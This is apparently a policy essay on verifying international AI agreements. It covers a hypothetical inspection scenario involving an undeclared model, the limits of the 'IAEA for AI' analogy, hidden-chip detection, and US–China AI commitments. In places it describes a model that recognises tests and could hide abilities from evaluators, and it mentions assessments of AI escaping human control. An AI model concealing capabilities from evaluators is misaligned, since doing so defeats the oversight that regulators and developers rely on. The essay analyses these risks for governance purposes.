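Suppose a country gives a verifier the power to test the model M, monitor it and inspect its developer without an invitation. No verifier has all these powers today. In January the developer submits a declaration that includes hashes of M's weights, instructions, tools and filters. The developer also lists its data centres and chips, and several employees sign a statement that the developer has no other model as strong as M. From then on, the developer must keep its logs and checkpoints.

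Outside evaluators spend six weeks on M with white-box access. They find no dangerous biological ability, but M often suspects it is being tested, and they run out of time to try it with more compute. They report both doubts to the verifier, who asks for closer monitoring of biology questions and unusually long tasks. In a strict chain, the process would have ended with the evaluation, because it raised no alarm.

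M goes on sale in March. In April, the hash of one filter no longer matches the declared hash. An engineer had loosened the filter so that it would stop blocking chemistry homework. The company restores it, testers confirm that it works, and the verifier treats the violation as inadvertent. The pre-deployment evaluation could not have caught the change, because the engineer made it afterward.

In June, power readings at one data centre suggest about 15 per cent more computation than the company declared. Such estimates are imprecise, so the verifier begins with a written question. The company must stop all deletion as soon as it receives the question. It replies that failed training runs explain the difference. The verifier re-runs a larger sample of records from that data centre, but the results are inconclusive.

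Two weeks later, an employee reports that the company is running N there. The employee saw N's test scores in May, before anyone had asked about electricity. The verifier therefore has two independent signals and orders an inspection.

Inspectors arrive the next morning and find a checkpoint that matches no declared model. The company says it is an abandoned early version of M, but the logs show that its training began after M's release. When evaluators give N the same tests as M, it crosses the danger threshold. The verifier finds that the company described M's abilities accurately but did not declare N.

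The verifier must also decide who was responsible, since the company rented the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations on their own premises or territory. If the data centre's owner should have noticed N and didn't report it, that failure counts against the owner. The verifier then sends the case to the regulator, which can fine the company and forbid it to use N until evaluators have finished their work.

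The company could have avoided most of this by running N in an undeclared building with its own power supply. M's test results would have been the same, the April mistake would have been the only mark on its record, and the meters in the declared data centres would have shown nothing unusual. If the employee had also stayed silent, the verifier would have had to rely on foreign intelligence or a lucky random visit. In the earlier table, all three layers miss this violation nine times out of ten.

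## Whether the comparison with nuclear safeguards holds

The imagined regime that caught N borrows heavily from the IAEA. The argument for doing so is that safeguards work well enough for nuclear material and AI resembles nuclear material in the respects that matter, so similar layers would work for AI. Critics have attacked both premises.

### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need enough access to know where the largest data centres are, check that no chips or weights go missing, and audit the models there against safety standards. It would also need credibility, meaning that almost every government would have to trust its expertise and neutrality.

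Brundage expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear technology because so few companies can make them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Governments also share some interests, since hardly anyone wants AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build. If an agency confirmed that everyone was meeting a minimum standard, no government would feel it had to abandon caution to keep up.

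The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that a country with leading AI companies may be a poor choice of inspector, because it might be lenient with them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Australia has no such companies, and it already hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests. The article acknowledges that China would not see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes Australia as one contributor to a multilateral body.

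### The case against it

Two of the main criticisms predate 2025. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, accept that the IAEA has been very successful, except in Iraq, but reject the comparison with AI. They argue that a state cannot build nuclear weapons without special materials, which leave measurable traces, whereas AI is general-purpose software that people use everywhere, making it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain". They would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also saw no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. The incidents of 2026 make that position harder to maintain, although none of them was a catastrophe.

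In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) doubts that the nuclear model works well enough to copy. The IAEA and the OPCW provide valuable information, but they depend on the Security Council and individual governments to act on it.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the IAEA strong on accountability, because inspectors can measure physical things, but strained on its power to correct violations. These ratings are one person's judgement. Rost mainly argues that an AI agency could copy the IAEA's organisation without gaining the ability to measure that made the IAEA's findings credible.

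### Counting chips instead of measuring ability

A verifier that cannot measure how dangerous M is can count chips instead, which is closer to IAEA practice than it may seem. Inspectors cannot tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about Iran's intentions even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings. Safeguards instead control a material that every nuclear weapon needs.

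Chips are a less reliable indicator of danger than nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is now, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. This objection applies more to a comparison with chemical weapons than to one with nuclear power, because uranium also has civilian uses. But weapons-grade uranium differs physically from reactor fuel, whereas a chip that has trained a cyberweapon looks like any other chip.

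Early research cited by the Lowy Institute suggests that patterns of electricity use can help separate AI training from other computation. That would help verify a cap on training, but it wouldn't distinguish a medical model from a dangerous one. The nuclear comparison therefore holds much better for rules about how much compute a developer may use than for rules about what its models can do.

### Copies leave nothing missing

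Material accounting works because taking 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. Copying M's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. A state that diverts plutonium still needs time to make a weapon from it, but a thief with suitable chips can run M almost at once.

The best answer to this objection is that using M requires chips. Hardware controls would limit anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies of M or use it to train a stronger model, but they would do little about a criminal with one server. The verifier would therefore have to stop the weights from leaving, or detect the transfer while it was happening, because an inspection a month later could not bring them back.

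### Who could inspect a model

A nuclear inspector can check a centrifuge without being able to enrich uranium, but Rost argues that an inspector checking an AI model's abilities may need to be about as capable as the model. If the model can recognise a test and hide an ability, a less capable inspector may not notice.

Brundage answers that better AI will also provide better AI auditors, though nobody knows for which risks this will work. The AI assistants in the Hugging Face investigation were uncritical, which is a reason for caution. But an ordinary technician can do much of the work, such as counting chips, comparing hashes and checking that a company has kept its logs, however capable the model is, so the objection is serious for evaluation but weak for most other verification work.

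Hiring is a more practical problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer alternatives in private industry than these engineers do.

Governments could afford to pay AI inspectors more. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying 100 AI inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimates imply that one data centre with 100,000 AI chips costs over €2 billion. It would be harder to persuade member states to pay inspectors several times what other international officials earn, and to find candidates who don't expect to work for the inspected companies afterwards.

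### Rules that go out of date

The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector who stayed for seven years, the OPCW's usual limit, would see between three and fourteen such cycles.

A treaty could fix the lasting parts, such as rights of access and the duty to keep records, and let a technical body revise the tests and thresholds. Afina and Lewis point to the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise the rules for radio at a world conference every three or four years. An AI body would have to work much faster. Governments would also be agreeing to limits they had not yet seen, which would make the treaty harder to ratify.

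### Finding hidden chips

Undeclared activity was the IAEA's worst failure in Iraq, and it is also where the imagined AI regime was weakest. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, who wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of chips into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape:** chips in monitored facilities must not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips must all go to monitored facilities.
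- **Detecting hidden capacity:** someone must find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think escape can be prevented because inspectors could, in the worst case, cut power to a whole facility. They also consider new chips manageable. Production depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need, so governments could track production at a few sites or halt it. Both conclusions concern technical feasibility and assume that governments cooperate.

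Hidden chips are harder to account for. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but it identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent, about 3 million chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, still enough to fill 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

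Nuclear inspectors would find such a gap extraordinary in a store of countable items. But no government has ever had to submit an initial report on its AI chips. If an agreement required one and tracked every new chip, finding hidden chips would mostly be a problem in the agreement's first years, because old chips wear out. However, better training methods also get more out of each chip.

Satellites can help find the larger sites. The comparison below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, with size measured in H100 chips or their equivalent.

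| Size of site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for such a small building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | Cooling units like those at hospitals and supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 chips | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

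Detection of data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 MW, or 10,000 chips. This figure rests on one public analysis, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to fix the boundary precisely, since the true detection rate below 10 MW could still be as high as about 50 per cent. Intelligence agencies may also do better. But the figure applies only to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a state conceals its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected.

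A falling compute requirement would first weaken the search for hidden sites. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁵ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s about a month at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after two years and about 120 after four. The verifier could still watch each monitored chip and track each new one, although more people could break the rules. But the search for hidden sites would have to cover tens of thousands of small data centres instead of about a thousand large ones. A hidden site would also draw only around 100 kilowatts, no more than millions of ordinary businesses each use.

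Stricter limits on training are safer on paper, but a hidden project may be able to break them more easily. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four proposals that would ban training above a fixed limit set that limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Reaching 10²⁷ in a month would take about a million H100s, which would be very hard to hide. Reaching 10²⁴, the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, would take only about 80 H100s running for a year.

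### What a finding achieves

If inspectors find a violation, the response depends on who committed it. A government can stop a company quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, apparently in the same episode.

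Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise this process, in which the government lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. They would prefer a new agency with clear rules. Clear rules would also help verification, because a company has more reason to cooperate with inspectors if it knows which findings lead to a shutdown and how it can end one. Still, the episode leaves little doubt that the American government can act against a company within its jurisdiction.

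Nobody has comparable power over the United States or China. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding it in violation, but Wasil notes that Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. The United States and China could also veto measures against themselves. States can also leave agreements. North Korea left the NPT, which requires only 90 days' notice, and the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Iran's more recent dispute with the IAEA shows that a finding can go unremedied for a long time.

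Finding a violation can be useful even if no one punishes it, because the other side can then stop restraining itself. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which no international agency oversaw. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

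That is a better precedent for the United States and China than the IAEA, whose comprehensive safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. In the treaty database used by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, all ten clauses that protect satellites and similar surveillance from interference come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. According to Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also suggested a two-party deal in September 2026, in which the United States and China would agree to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

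But responding in kind takes time. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from being able to make a weapon, so that others would have time to react. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI might be months, but could conceivably be hours or less. If a hidden project could gain a decisive lead in weeks, even a correct finding might come too late for its rivals to respond.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs a deal. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. If American companies held back new models for testing, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead might survive. This is a reasonable argument for starting with domestic verification, although that would not show what Chinese developers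 were doing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official Chinese list in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers AI in three sentences and does not mention verification. The Greek outlet InfoCom notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

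In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which actions count as major.

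| Commitment | What the other side could verify |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | That the meetings take place |
| Channel for incidents | Perhaps a report of an incident that reached its own territory, but not silence about one that stayed inside a foreign company |
| Exchange of testing methods | Whether the methods work, but not whether the other country uses them |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Almost nothing, since an attack may look the same whether or not a person approved it |

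None of this is verification, though some of it could help prepare for it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. Shared testing methods would also make it easier to agree later on what a test result means.

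More ambitious steps look unlikely soon. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Chinese companies have begun to disclose more. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes independent evaluations, and DeepSeek has paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. An American verifier would still have to take these reports largely on trust, but it could use them to ask more specific questions.

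### The agency and its tools

The claim that an "IAEA for AI" would fail as an institution is separate from the claim that the IAEA's tools would not work on AI. Afina and Lewis argue mainly for the second, citing the differences between uranium and software, while Wasil's evidence bears on the first. Even with excellent instruments, an agency could be unable to act against a great power. It could also be well supported and fail because it had no way to find small data centres.

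Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI, modelled on the OPCW, rather than giving the IAEA extra work. They would still use continuous remote monitoring, which international inspectorates in their database used eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

Robert Trager of Oxford University, a co-author of *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposes an international standards body in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. According to a Bulgarian summary, Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the body would judge whether governments regulate their developers properly, as an international task force does for money laundering, but would send no inspectors into companies.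 Countries that met the standards would trade AI technology only with each other.

Unlike the IAEA, such a body could punish a country with exclusion from trade without needing a Security Council vote. This penalty would probably work best on countries that import their AI, and worst on the United States and China, which other countries could hardly do without. The body would also depend on national regulators to discover what companies were doing, so those regulators would still need most of the verification tools.

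| IAEA tool | Closest AI equivalent | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting fuel assemblies | Counting chips | Well for new chips, poorly for those already sold |
| Seals | Hashes of weights and logs | Well for showing that a file is unchanged, but a hash cannot show that nobody copied it |
| Measuring a random sample of containers | Re-running a random sample of records | Well if the violation involves many records |
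| Detection deadlines based on conversion time | Deadlines based on how soon a developer could cross a danger threshold | Poorly, because nobody can yet estimate that time with confidence |
| Swipes that pick up uranium particles | None | Not at all, since deleted files leave no comparable trace |
| Special inspections | Inspections of suspected data centres | With the same weakness, because a state can refuse |

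The nuclear safeguards tools that transfer well to AI mostly check what a developer has declared. A government could use them on its own companies now, without waiting for an international agency.
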